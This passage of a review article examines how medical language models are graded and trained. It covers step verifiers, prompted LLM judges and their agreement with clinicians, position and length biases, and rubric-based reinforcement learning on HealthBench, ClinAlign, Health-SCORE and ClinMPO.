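|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 75.10% | 73.06% | 76.12% |
| Llama 3.1, MedMCQA | 62.59% | 61.22% | 62.85% |
| Meerkat, MedQA | 75.81% | 70.07% | 76.04% |
| Meerkat, MedMCQA | 62.71% | 60.46% | 63.23% |
| UltraMedical, MedQA | 78.00% | 78.79% | 79.10% |
| UltraMedical, MedMCQA | 66.24% | 65.67% | 66.77% |

Taking the top-scored argument did worse than majority voting in five of the six settings, by up to 5.7 points. Weighted voting beat majority voting in all six, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 points. The largest gain is about 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, and only that gain remained statistically significant after correction for six comparisons.

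Weighted voting is less affected when the verifier scores one argument far too high, because each argument can add at most 1 to its answer's total.

Med-PRM's own results were better on both counts. For Llama on MedQA, where majority voting started from almost the same accuracy in both studies, weighted voting added 3.4 points with Med-PRM and 1.0 with the trained Qwen model. Best-of-64 also beat majority voting in all three of the Med-PRM comparisons above. So Med-PRM seems to have been the better selector, even though its PRMScore was only 56.1%, compared with 86.6% for the trained Qwen model.

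This comparison is rough because the two groups ran separate tests, each with its own sample of 64 arguments. Differences in training data could plausibly explain the reversal. Med-PRM learned from arguments that a model wrote while trying to answer questions, so they contained the kind of mistakes it later had to rank. The judge that labelled those arguments was also given the correct answers. The MedPRMBench model learned mainly to recognise deliberately inserted errors, which may look quite different from the mistakes that lead a model to the wrong option.

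Weighted voting requires answers that a program can group and count, such as the options A to D, and most medical advice doesn't take that form. Two paragraphs on when to restart an anticoagulant may give the same advice in different words, and deciding whether they do is itself a grading problem. For free text, a verifier usually has to pick a single answer, as EVAL's reward model did when it chose the best of five and gained only about a point at ordinary temperatures.

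### A verifier that looks things up

A clinician who sees a score of 0.08 for step 5 knows where to look but not what is wrong. Med-PRM has this limitation, and it can use only the passages it receives at the start. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with Med-TIV, a verifier that writes out its reasoning and can search for evidence while it judges.

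Med-TIV analyses a question and an argument, and can search about 24 million passages from research abstracts and medical textbooks as it does so. It reads the three closest matches, continues its analysis and may search again. It then scores the whole argument 1 if it has no errors and 0 otherwise. Unlike Med-PRM, it does not score each step separately, though its written analysis can discuss individual steps.

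In one example, a man with bladder cancer hears ringing in his ears a week after his first chemotherapy. The exam question asks how the drug responsible attacks the cancer. The argument being checked is that the drug is a taxane, one of a group that acts on a cell's internal scaffolding. Med-TIV identifies cisplatin as a drug often used for this cancer, searches for its side effects, and finds hearing damage among them. Cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA, so Med-TIV rejects the argument. A clinician can follow this reasoning and check the retrieved passage, which a score alone would not allow.

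### How Med-TIV learned to judge

Zhang and colleagues trained Med-TIV by reinforcement learning, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. They used Med-PRM's dataset without its step labels, keeping only the label for each whole argument. In each of two rounds they used 20,000 arguments, half of them labelled correct. The model judged each argument several times. Each judgement received a reward of 1 if it matched the label and followed the required format, and usually 0 otherwise.

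An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. RSIMed makes the same comparison but also divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight attempts are right, the right ones get an advantage of 0.25 and the wrong ones get −0.75. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing, so the researchers filtered out such arguments before each round.

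This removes the need to label each step, but it may bring back the problem of the AFP case. Zhang and colleagues describe the whole-argument labels as human annotations. Yun and colleagues, who built the dataset, mention human annotation only for their 180-step check, and they say conventional whole-argument labels depend only on the final answer. If the dataset's labels do too, an argument with an invented finding and the right diagnosis counts as free of errors, and training rewarded Med-TIV for accepting it.

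### Med-TIV's gains, and how much came from searching

In the main tests, other models wrote up to 32 arguments per question. Med-TIV discarded the arguments it judged wrong, and the most common answer among those that remained became the final answer. These are the results on MedQA.

| Model writing the arguments | Single argument | Majority vote | Majority vote among accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
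| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.96% | 66.38% | 75.26% |
| AlphaMed 7B | 71.01% | 74.23% | 75.65% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.21% | 75.26% | 75.96% |

Zhang and colleagues report a 23.5% relative improvement on MedQA for the smallest Qwen model, or 14.3 percentage points. On MedXpertQA, a harder exam, their reported 32.0% improvement is a rise from 12.15% to 16.04%. When Med-PRM chose among arguments from the same Qwen model, with the same search collection, accuracy on MedQA was 69.99%, so Med-TIV was clearly the better selector in this comparison.

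The gain over plain majority voting shrinks quickly as the answering model improves, from 8.9 points to 1.4 and then 0.7. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Med-TIV is built on, scores about 71% on MedQA by itself, ten points more than the small Qwen model. Med-TIV may therefore help partly by working out the answer itself and rejecting arguments that reach a different one, as it did in the cisplatin case. This would help less when the answering model is stronger than Med-TIV.

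Searching contributed little to exam accuracy. In a separate comparison with the small Qwen model, reinforcement learning without search raised accuracy from 60.96% to 69.60%, and adding search raised it to 70.54%. With AlphaMed, search added 1.02 points. Exam questions test established knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter model has often already learned, so search might matter more for recent guidelines. But the search collection is poorly suited to those, because it holds abstracts and textbooks and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, may lack new findings and regional guidelines.

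The written reasons improve on a bare score, but the training doesn't reward their quality. An attempt that reaches the right verdict through a false claim gets the same reward as one with a sound explanation. The experiments measure exam accuracy, so they don't show how often clinicians would agree with the explanations.

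## Asking a general language model to grade

A general language model can be prompted to grade answers without the expert grades, planted errors or labelled steps used to train reward models. If it agrees with clinicians as well as a trained model does, there may be little reason to collect thousands of expert grades.

### Grading a summary in 22 seconds

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on language models' summaries of patients' earlier visits, written from hospital notes. Seven physicians had scored 200 of these summaries on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The researchers set aside 40 summaries for testing. Each judge received the same notes, summary and scoring form as the physicians and graded every summary seven times.

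The group's main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between the physicians' median scores and the judge's. The ICC compares the differences between graded items with the disagreement between graders, and a value of 1 means perfect consistency.

| Judge | Set-up | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Prompted, five examples | 0.818 |
| o3-mini | Prompted, no examples | 0.803 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, no examples | 0.730 |
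| Qwen 2.5 32B, DeepSeek's version | Prompted, no examples | 0.721 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on physicians' scores | 0.560 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted, no examples | 0.332 |

The agreement between o3-mini and the physicians is slightly weaker than the ICC of 0.818 suggests. This version of the ICC ignores constant differences, so a judge that always gave one point more than the physicians could still score 1. o3-mini's scores usually equalled the physicians' or exceeded them by a point. The ICC also measures the reliability of the average of the two sets of scores. The equivalent figure for agreement between the two sets is 0.818 / (2 − 0.818) = 0.69.

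Training improved Llama a great deal, but the model still did much worse than the larger prompted models. It was trained on only 160 summaries, so this is a weak test of how well training would work with more data.

Grading by a language model costs far less than grading by a physician. Croxford and colleagues assumed that a physician's time costs $300 an hour, so the ten minutes a physician spent on each summary cost $50. The best model judge took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. The difference would be large even for short answers. At two minutes per answer and the same hourly rate, one physician would cost $14,300 to grade a set of 1,430 EVAL answers, while the judge would cost about $72 at 5 cents each.

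### Checking replies to surgical patients

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* is closer to EVAL's task because the judge grades answers to questions. Patients at two Mayo Clinic sites sent an automated assistant 1,285 messages about their operations. Two physicians independently classified each reply and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician when necessary.

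The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed to check first whether the message was within the assistant's scope, then whether the reply was correct and safe or had properly declined to answer. It also received approved clinical guidance. The researchers refined the instructions on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then left them unchanged for the real messages.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
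|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians judge correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians judge wrong | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The judge agreed with the physicians on 93.4% of replies, compared with 72.2% for a program that accepts every reply, and kappa was 0.837. It caught 90.2% of the wrong replies and accepted 94.6% of the correct ones. EVAL's reward model caught a similar share of wrong answers in the low-temperature part of its external test, but accepted only 72.6% of the correct ones. The comparison is encouraging for prompted judges, although the tasks differ and the reward model had no guidance to consult.

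Half of the 50 replies the judge wrongly rejected gave relevant information but didn't quite answer the question, for instance about timing. The 35 wrong replies it accepted are more worrying. The judge and the assistant both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a misunderstanding that produced a wrong reply could also lead the judge to accept it. Grading the same replies with a different model would show how often this happened.

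### Giving the judge an expert's reasoning

A language model that grades answers without reference material has to rely on its own medical knowledge. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced MedThink-Bench, a set of difficult questions from public datasets for which ten medical experts agreed on step-by-step reasoning. The researchers graded the reasoning of 12 language models using experts, text similarity, a judge model alone, and a judge model that was also given the experts' reasoning.

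ColBERT compares embeddings of the model's answer and the expert's, which can easily miss a wrong transfusion threshold. The judge can instead be instructed to check specifically whether the thresholds match. However, experts must write the reasoning for every new question, and a judge that follows it too closely might reject a valid but different argument.

*Artificial Authority* describes VeriFact, a system that checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. It agreed more with clinicians as it retrieved more facts for the judge.

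### A separate rubric for every patient

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested whether a language model could write the grading criteria too. They studied Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's record. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians from a group of 20 wrote separate rubrics, and a language model applied them. It gave each criterion a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the clinician set its weight wᵢ:

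note score = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recording a new dose, 3 for completeness and 2 for not repeating the existing chart. A note that fails only on the dose scores 50%.

Before writing a rubric, each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes. The group accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was higher than the worst note's highest. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. The accepted rubrics separated best from worst by a median of 83%, partly because they were selected this way.

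OpenAI's o3 then wrote one rubric per case. Each rubric ranked ten notes, and Shah and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.42 means that they agree on 71% of pairs.

| Hyperscribe versions | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
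|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

For the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with clinicians' rubrics about as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. About two-thirds of the change from earlier versions came from clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The median note score had risen from about 84% to 95%, which left smaller differences by which to rank the notes.

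Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to better rubrics from o3. However, they report generating only one o3 rubric per case, so they presumably used the same rubrics to grade all seven versions. The change therefore more likely came from the notes. One language model also applied every rubric, which could make the rankings more alike than clinicians' own rankings would be.

A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50, and one from o3 cost about 2 cents. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

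### How much clinicians agree

Results from language model judges are hard to interpret without knowing how well clinicians agree with each other on the same task. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, asked four medical experts to choose the better of two summaries or call a tie. All four agreed on only 19.2% of comparisons, and at least three agreed on 54.0%. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across datasets.

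Agreement can be much higher. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers graded 900 answers to questions from a German guideline on oral cancer. The ICC for the average of their grades was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity, which corresponds to about 0.89 and 0.48 for a single reviewer.

The difference comes largely from what the graders had to decide. They can check many questions about accuracy against a guideline, but clarity is partly a matter of taste. Chen and colleagues' experts had to combine coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance into a single preference, often between two acceptable summaries. Their low agreement doesn't mean that doctors would disagree as much about whether a dose is wrong.

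Agreement also depends on how the text is written. In the VeriFact study, clinicians spent 1,618 hours annotating 13,290 statements. They agreed on 88.5% of short claims that a language model had extracted from model-written summaries, but on only 66.6% of full sentences that clinicians had written. A long sentence can be partly right, and its author may have known things that aren't in the record.

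### Matching one expert among several

Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert in 83% of comparisons, but with the majority in only 51.6%. The first figure is easy to reach because when four experts split between summary A, summary B and a tie, almost any verdict will match at least one of them. Going by the published agreement rates, a judge that picked one of the three verdicts at random would do so between 60% and 76% of the time across all comparisons.

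Comparing the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other is more informative, but it can still hide important differences. Suppose two experts each grade 80% of answers correctly on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 68% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs, will agree with each expert just as often, even if all its mistakes are failures to notice missing warnings.

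A panel can correct individual experts' mistakes, so a majority of three such experts would be right almost 90% of the time. Running the judge three times would not help, because it would overlook the same warnings each time. A hospital that used the judge for every answer would repeat the mistake throughout its system.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six publicly downloadable models as judges of German hospital texts. Replacing an expert panel with one of the better judges for each task changed 57.2% of the ratings and 41.7% of the winners in head-to-head comparisons. Some changes are to be expected, because single experts also differ from a panel's consensus. But on summaries of clinical reports, all the judges were further from the consensus than the experts typically were.

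The chosen judge detected 90% of the errors in patient letters that experts considered major or critical, but it also raised many false alarms. A clinician could use it to decide which letters to read first, but not which to leave unread.

### Preferences for position, style and length

When a judge compares two texts, their order can affect the result. In the study by Chen and colleagues, swapping the summaries changed GPT-4's verdict in 12% to 36% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. In the German study, the rate was 17% to 34% across judges. Google's MedGemma agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second.

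Chen and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie unless the same summary won twice. This doubles the number of comparisons, and a tie doesn't show which summary is better. But a tie is often reasonable, because the experts were frequently divided on the same pairs. Grading one answer at a time avoids the effect of order.

The medical evidence that judges favour their own style is weaker. Pakull and colleagues found that experts chose human-written discharge summaries in 84.6% of comparisons, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose them in 66.3%. They conclude that judges favour text written by models, but random mistakes would also pull the judge's figure towards 50%. They also found that swapping the order of the two summaries moved verdicts towards the model's summary more often than towards the human one. A judge that favoured whichever text came first would produce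 the same pattern if they counted changes from the order with the human text first.

Neither clinical study found that judges mainly favour their own writing. The Qwen model that wrote the German summaries moved towards them less often than some other judges did. Croxford and colleagues found that GPT-4o graded its own summaries more harshly than Mixtral did, though Mixtral was generally lenient. The evidence is clearer outside medicine. *Artificial Authority* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones, even when people preferred the human-written ones.

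In the German data, the judge also seems to prefer longer texts. On report summaries, gpt-oss-120b rated succinctness 1.31 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale, and thoroughness 0.48 points lower. Both errors would favour longer texts. It also rated accuracy 0.66 points too high, which matters more for safety. Subtracting the average error could correct a consistent bias, but this may not work for other texts. For example, the judge scored the usefulness of report summaries too high and that of nursing summaries too low.

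Judges also have trouble with omissions. *Artificial Authority* reports a test of five judges on 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the judges matched clinicians' labels 97.6% of the time for agreement with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% for missing content and 48.6% for empathy. The 97.6% figure is high partly because serious problems were rare and many answers were acceptable.

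### Better prompts and panels of judges

Researchers have tried to improve judges with more detailed instructions, but the results conflict. In *Artificial Authority*, one GPT-4o judge had an average error of 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding graded examples reduced it to 0.94, and adding scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. But in the German study, detailed rules increased the errors of all six models when they rated single texts.

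Adding examples to the prompt also has unpredictable effects. Examples improved all six German judges in head-to-head comparisons. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, five examples slightly helped o3-mini but lowered GPT-4o's ICC from 0.730 to 0.698, and a single example lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ICC from 0.332 to 0.004.

Some researchers use several judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) found that a jury of language models could match physicians in checking facts in clinical summaries, with a kappa of about 0.81. But a panel gave no clear benefit in the German study.

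Discussion between judges can even make the grades worse. Croxford and colleagues had several copies of o3-mini discuss each summary, at a cost of 16 cents. The panel reached an ICC of 0.768, while a single copy given no examples reached 0.803. In one case, the panel gave a summary 5 for organisation after two copies praised its chronological order. A single copy flagged an event at the wrong time and gave the summary 3, as the physicians had.

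### When training is still worth its cost

Prompted judges are much quicker to set up and can grade answers on any topic, whereas EVAL's reward model learned from only 13 questions about bleeding. Switching to a better general model can improve a judge without new labels. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini raised the ICC from 0.730 to 0.803 with the same prompt. But a hospital still needs clinicians' grades to check the judge, and needs to repeat the check when the model changes.

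A small trained model is cheaper when there are very many answers to grade. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions with eight answers each requires 80,000 scores, which would cost $4,000 at 5 cents each for a single pass through the questions. EVAL's reward model can run on a laptop, with no fee per answer.

A trained model run locally also keeps patients' data inside the hospital and can stay the same for years, whereas a company may change or withdraw the model behind a prompted judge. General models that a hospital can download have the same advantages. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, run on the health system's own servers, reached an ICC of 0.721, well above the trained Llama model, but it needs far more powerful hardware than a laptop.

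Training a grader makes most sense when a hospital has one recurring task and already has graded examples. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded.

The amount and type of training data may explain why trained graders beat prompted models in some comparisons and lose in others. On MedPRMBench, a small model trained on 13,740 similar arguments beat GPT-5.4, which scored 75.4%. Croxford and colleagues' Llama model, trained on 160 summaries, did clearly worse than prompted judges. Researchers could test this more directly on EVAL's 10,010 graded answers by giving a prompted judge the guidelines, running it on the same answers as the reward model, and comparing how many wrong answers each accepts.

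## Training models on clinicians' criteria

EVAL's reward model could only choose among answers that a language model had already written. Other groups use reinforcement learning to train the language model itself, with a reward based on clinicians' criteria. They report large gains, mostly on HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025.

### HealthBench and its scores

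HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, some with patients and some with clinicians. For these, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026).

*Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, reproduces a question from HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. In it, an obstetrics resident is treating a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant and has gestational diabetes. She takes 16 units of insulin, and her fasting glucose is about 105 mg/dL. The American guideline advises more intensive treatment above 95 mg/dL, and the resident asks whether to raise the dose to 20 units.

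To score an answer, GPT-4.1 acts as a prompted judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Every criterion carries a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. The score is the sum of points for all criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. Suppose the physicians had written these criteria for the insulin question (they are invented):

- recommends a small increase in the dose (+7)
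- warns about low blood sugar (+5)
- recommends checks on the baby (+4)
- tells the resident that no follow-up is needed (−4)

The highest possible total is 16. An answer that recommends a small increase and warns about low blood sugar scores 12/16, or 75%. If it also tells the resident that no follow-up is needed, it scores 8/16, or 50%. The physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 grades the answers, so a high score means that GPT-4.1 found in the answer what the physicians had asked for.

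Dou and colleagues write that no model scored above 32% on the Hard subset when OpenAI released it, and that many leading models scored 0. The table gives later scores, in per cent, from Dou and colleagues; from *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes the successor to Baichuan's model; and from *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on rubrics.

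| Model | HealthBench | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 46.2 |
| Baichuan-M3 | – | 44.4 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained by Lyu and colleagues | 59.5 | 33.4 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, before that training | 46.8 | 15.0 |

The Baichuan-M3 team reports that its model outperforms GPT-5.2 on the Hard subset. But the model's score is lower than the one OpenAI reported earlier for GPT-5, perhaps because the two teams ran the test differently.

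### From criteria to rewards

The simplest way to use such criteria would be to write answers that meet them and train a model to imitate those answers. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, guided by the physicians' criteria and a clinician's ideal answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the 9,000 answers. The model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 other questions. This result from one small model does not rule out imitation in general, but it led the group to turn to reinforcement learning.

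All the groups in this section use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as in RSIMed and Med-TIV. GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to the same question.

*Baichuan-M3* gives a formula for turning criteria into a reward:

reward = (Σ wᵢaᵢ + N) / Σ |wᵢ|.

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, between −10 and 10, and aᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. N is the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

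With the invented insulin criteria, N is 4 and the denominator is 20. The answer that scored 75% gets a reward of (12 + 4) / 20 = 0.80, and false reassurance about follow-up lowers it to 0.60. An answer that meets no criterion still gets 0.20, which does no harm because GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same question.

When Dou and colleagues asked the judge whether an answer met a negative criterion, which describes a mistake, it often assessed whether the answer was good instead of whether it contained the mistake. They solved this by writing separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

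### ClinAlign: physicians revise draft rubrics

Lyu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical questions from 103,575 in public datasets. Each question came with two answers, and three physicians independently chose the better one. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.47. The physicians agreed with each other more than with the users who had originally rated the answers, which is a reason to pay physicians to make these choices.

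GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on the two answers and the physicians' choice between them. One physician suggested changes and another checked the result. They settled 75.3% of the rubrics in one round and the rest in two or three.

The work took 111 physicians 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, or 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. A clinician's rubric cost $29.50 in the study by Shah and colleagues. If the hours include the choices between answers as well as the revisions, each reading took about a minute, which is very little time to compare two long answers or check 20 criteria.

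Many of the physicians' changes applied to whole classes of questions, so the group condensed them into 119 principles. The principles depend on the urgency of the question, the uncertainty, the user's expertise and the kind of task. When a diagnosis requires an examination, for example, the answer should state this and not give a definite diagnosis. GPT-5.1 finds the principles that fit a new question and turns them into criteria. The group used this method to produce rubrics for another 16,872 questions without asking physicians to write or revise each one.

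Qwen3-32B, a cheaper judge than GPT-4.1, judged the answers during training. It agreed with GPT-4.1, HealthBench's official judge, on 87.6% of 11,446 decisions about HealthBench criteria. This comparison doesn't measure how well either model agrees with physicians.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The reasoning and safety scores come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test, and the creative writing score comes from Arena-Hard-v2, a general-purpose test.

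| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | Hard subset | Medical reasoning | Medical safety | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| From principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 51.0 |
| From principles, more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 61.3 |

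On the Hard subset, the drafts alone gained 16.0 points and the revised rubrics gained 17.7. This suggests that the revisions, which were probably the slower part of the work, added little on difficult questions. They were more useful in medical reasoning and on HealthBench as a whole, where they added 4.1 points. These results don't show that expert input was unnecessary, because the drafts already used the physicians' choices between answers.

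Lyu and colleagues argue that the physicians' revisions made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. Their safety scores don't support this, since the model trained on unrevised drafts scored 3.6 points higher, though the difference may be due to chance.

The rise in creative writing scores, from 13.2 to as much as 61.3, is surprising for a model trained only on medical questions. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to better general habits, such as following the user's intent and organising the answer. The model may instead have learned a style that automatic judges score highly, in which case some of the HealthBench gain could have the same cause. Clinicians could help settle this by comparing answers from before and after training, but the main results include no such comparison.

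It is also unclear how much of the physicians' work was used in training. Training typically stopped within 20 steps, with a batch size of 64. If that means 64 questions per step, it used at most 1,280 questions, fewer than a fifth of those with revised rubrics. In a separate experiment with much longer training, scores on the Hard subset kept rising as the number of different questions increased from 1,000 to 20,000.

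### Health-SCORE: 29 criteria for every question

Yang and colleagues reused HealthBench's rubrics to avoid the cost of new ones. They took the criteria for the benchmark's health data tasks, such as interpreting laboratory results or writing a clinical note, and grouped them by embedding similarity. For example, one criterion might penalise invented patient details and another invented laboratory results, but both concern fabrication. After checking the groups by hand, they wrote 29 general criteria, including one against making up clinical information.

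Most questions need only some of the 29 criteria, so a language model rates each one's relevance to the question on a five-point scale, and the system keeps those with high ratings. It keeps an average of 11.5, close to the average of 10.5 that physicians wrote for each of these conversations. A judge adds a point for each desirable criterion the answer meets and subtracts a point for each undesirable criterion it meets.

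Giving every criterion equal points keeps the reward simple but discards the physicians' judgement of what matters most. A fabricated laboratory result lowers the reward no more than a lesser fault does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not account for differences in severity.

The Health-SCORE team trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and compared Health-SCORE with four other rewards. The first measured only whether the answer followed the user's instructions, the second used five broad criteria, the third used criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and the fourth used criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Health-SCORE did better than the first three and about as well as the fourth. The team plots these results but does not state the gains in the text. They trained each version only once, so small differences could be due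 to chance.

Selecting the relevant criteria made a large difference. Scores run from 0 to 1. The researchers used a translation of CSEDB, a Chinese test with its own criteria for safety and effectiveness.

| Model | Test | All 29 criteria | Relevant criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench, health data | 0.051 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-8B | CSEDB | 0.263 | 0.418 |
| Qwen3-32B | HealthBench, health data | 0.279 | 0.416 |
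| Qwen3-32B | CSEDB | 0.393 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5 | HealthBench, health data | 0.486 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5 | CSEDB | 0.491 | 0.568 |

Yang and colleagues only put the criteria in GPT-5's prompt and did not train it. The Qwen models' instructions also included criteria during training. If the instructions included criteria in the tests too, part of the Qwen models' gain over the starting model comes from being told what to include and would disappear without the criteria in the instructions.

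The group graded all answers with physicians' criteria from HealthBench or expert criteria from CSEDB, never with Health-SCORE itself. This precaution is sensible, but it provides only limited independence on the health data tasks, because Health-SCORE's 29 criteria condense what HealthBench's physicians tend to ask for. CSEDB is a better test because other experts wrote its criteria. GPT-4.1 was the judge in both cases, so a style that it overrates would raise both scores.

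### ClinMPO: a reward model for psychiatry

In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model instead of prompting a judge with a separate rubric for each question. Five psychiatrists developed seven criteria that apply to every answer. Five criteria cover the cause of the disorder, symptoms, examination findings, differential diagnosis and treatment. The other two cover clarity and organisation.

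The training examples came from 4,474 psychiatric articles. GPT-5 turned their findings into multiple-choice questions with explanations, and the group generated more versions of each explanation to target particular criteria. This produced 18,569 scored examples without an expert grading each one. Five experts reviewed 1,857 of them and found 83.1% acceptable. At that rate, about 3,100 unacceptable examples went into training.

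The reward model, ClinRM, is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. It receives the question, the correct option and the answer, and scores the answer on all seven criteria. Because it needs the correct option, it could not check answers to a doctor's new question.

An answer gets 0 or 2 points for each of the five clinical criteria, and −1 or 1 each for clarity and organisation. Lin and colleagues write that the lower range for presentation gives clinical content more influence. The clinical criteria do count for more as a group, since they can change the reward by 10 points, compared with 4 for presentation. But making an unclear answer clear raises the reward by 2 points, as much as correcting its treatment plan does. When the other scores tie, presentation determines the direction of training, as similarity does in RSIMed.

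The group first fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 on 7,112 psychiatric exam questions. It then trained them further on the same questions with ClinMPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses ClinRM's scores as the reward. For comparison, plain GRPO rewarded the models only for choosing the correct option. The table shows accuracy on 1,737 other questions, in per cent.

| Model size | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Plain GRPO | ClinMPO |
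|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.06 | 23.49 | 23.83 | 24.29 |
| 1.7 billion | 24.81 | 26.19 | 25.85 | 26.83 |
| 4 billion | 24.76 | 28.09 | 28.61 | 30.40 |
| 8 billion | 28.27 | 30.69 | 31.03 | 32.35 |

ClinMPO came first at every model size, but its lead over plain GRPO was small. At 8 billion parameters the lead was 23 questions, which could easily be due to chance. The group reports significance tests only for gains over the starting models, which were significant for both the 4-billion model (5.6 points) and the 8-billion model (4.1 points).

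The scores are low because of how the group chose the test questions. It ran 13 language models on 8,849 questions and kept those that fewer than nine models answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 84% on the full collection but only 32.9% on the test, and 300 medical students averaged 30.85%. This method selects difficult questions, but also ambiguous ones and any with a wrong answer key.

Qwen3-8B was one of the 13 models, so the selection favoured questions it had got wrong. A version that made different mistakes would tend to score higher, even if it was no better at psychiatry. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the questions the trained version got right and those the starting model did. This implies that the trained version failed about two-thirds of the 491 questions the starting model had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 400 that the starting model had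 got wrong. The researchers interpret this as a substantial reorganisation of the model's responses, but both versions may also have been guessing on many of these questions.

### Clinicians compare the psychiatric explanations

Lin and colleagues also had three clinicians score explanations from the 8-billion-parameter model before and after training. The clinicians rated answers to 521 of the test questions without knowing which version had written them.

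| Criterion | Better after training | No change | Worse after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical content | 48.9% | 28.8% | 22.3% |
| Clarity | 63.9% | 33.6% | 2.5% |
| Organisation | 44.7% | 53.2% | 2.1% |

The clinicians' evaluation is better evidence than a judge's score because clinicians read the answers themselves. The improvement in clinical content is substantial, although the clinicians applied the same criteria used in the reward and could see the correct option. But they compared ClinMPO only with the starting model, so the gain may come partly or mostly from the initial fine-tuning.

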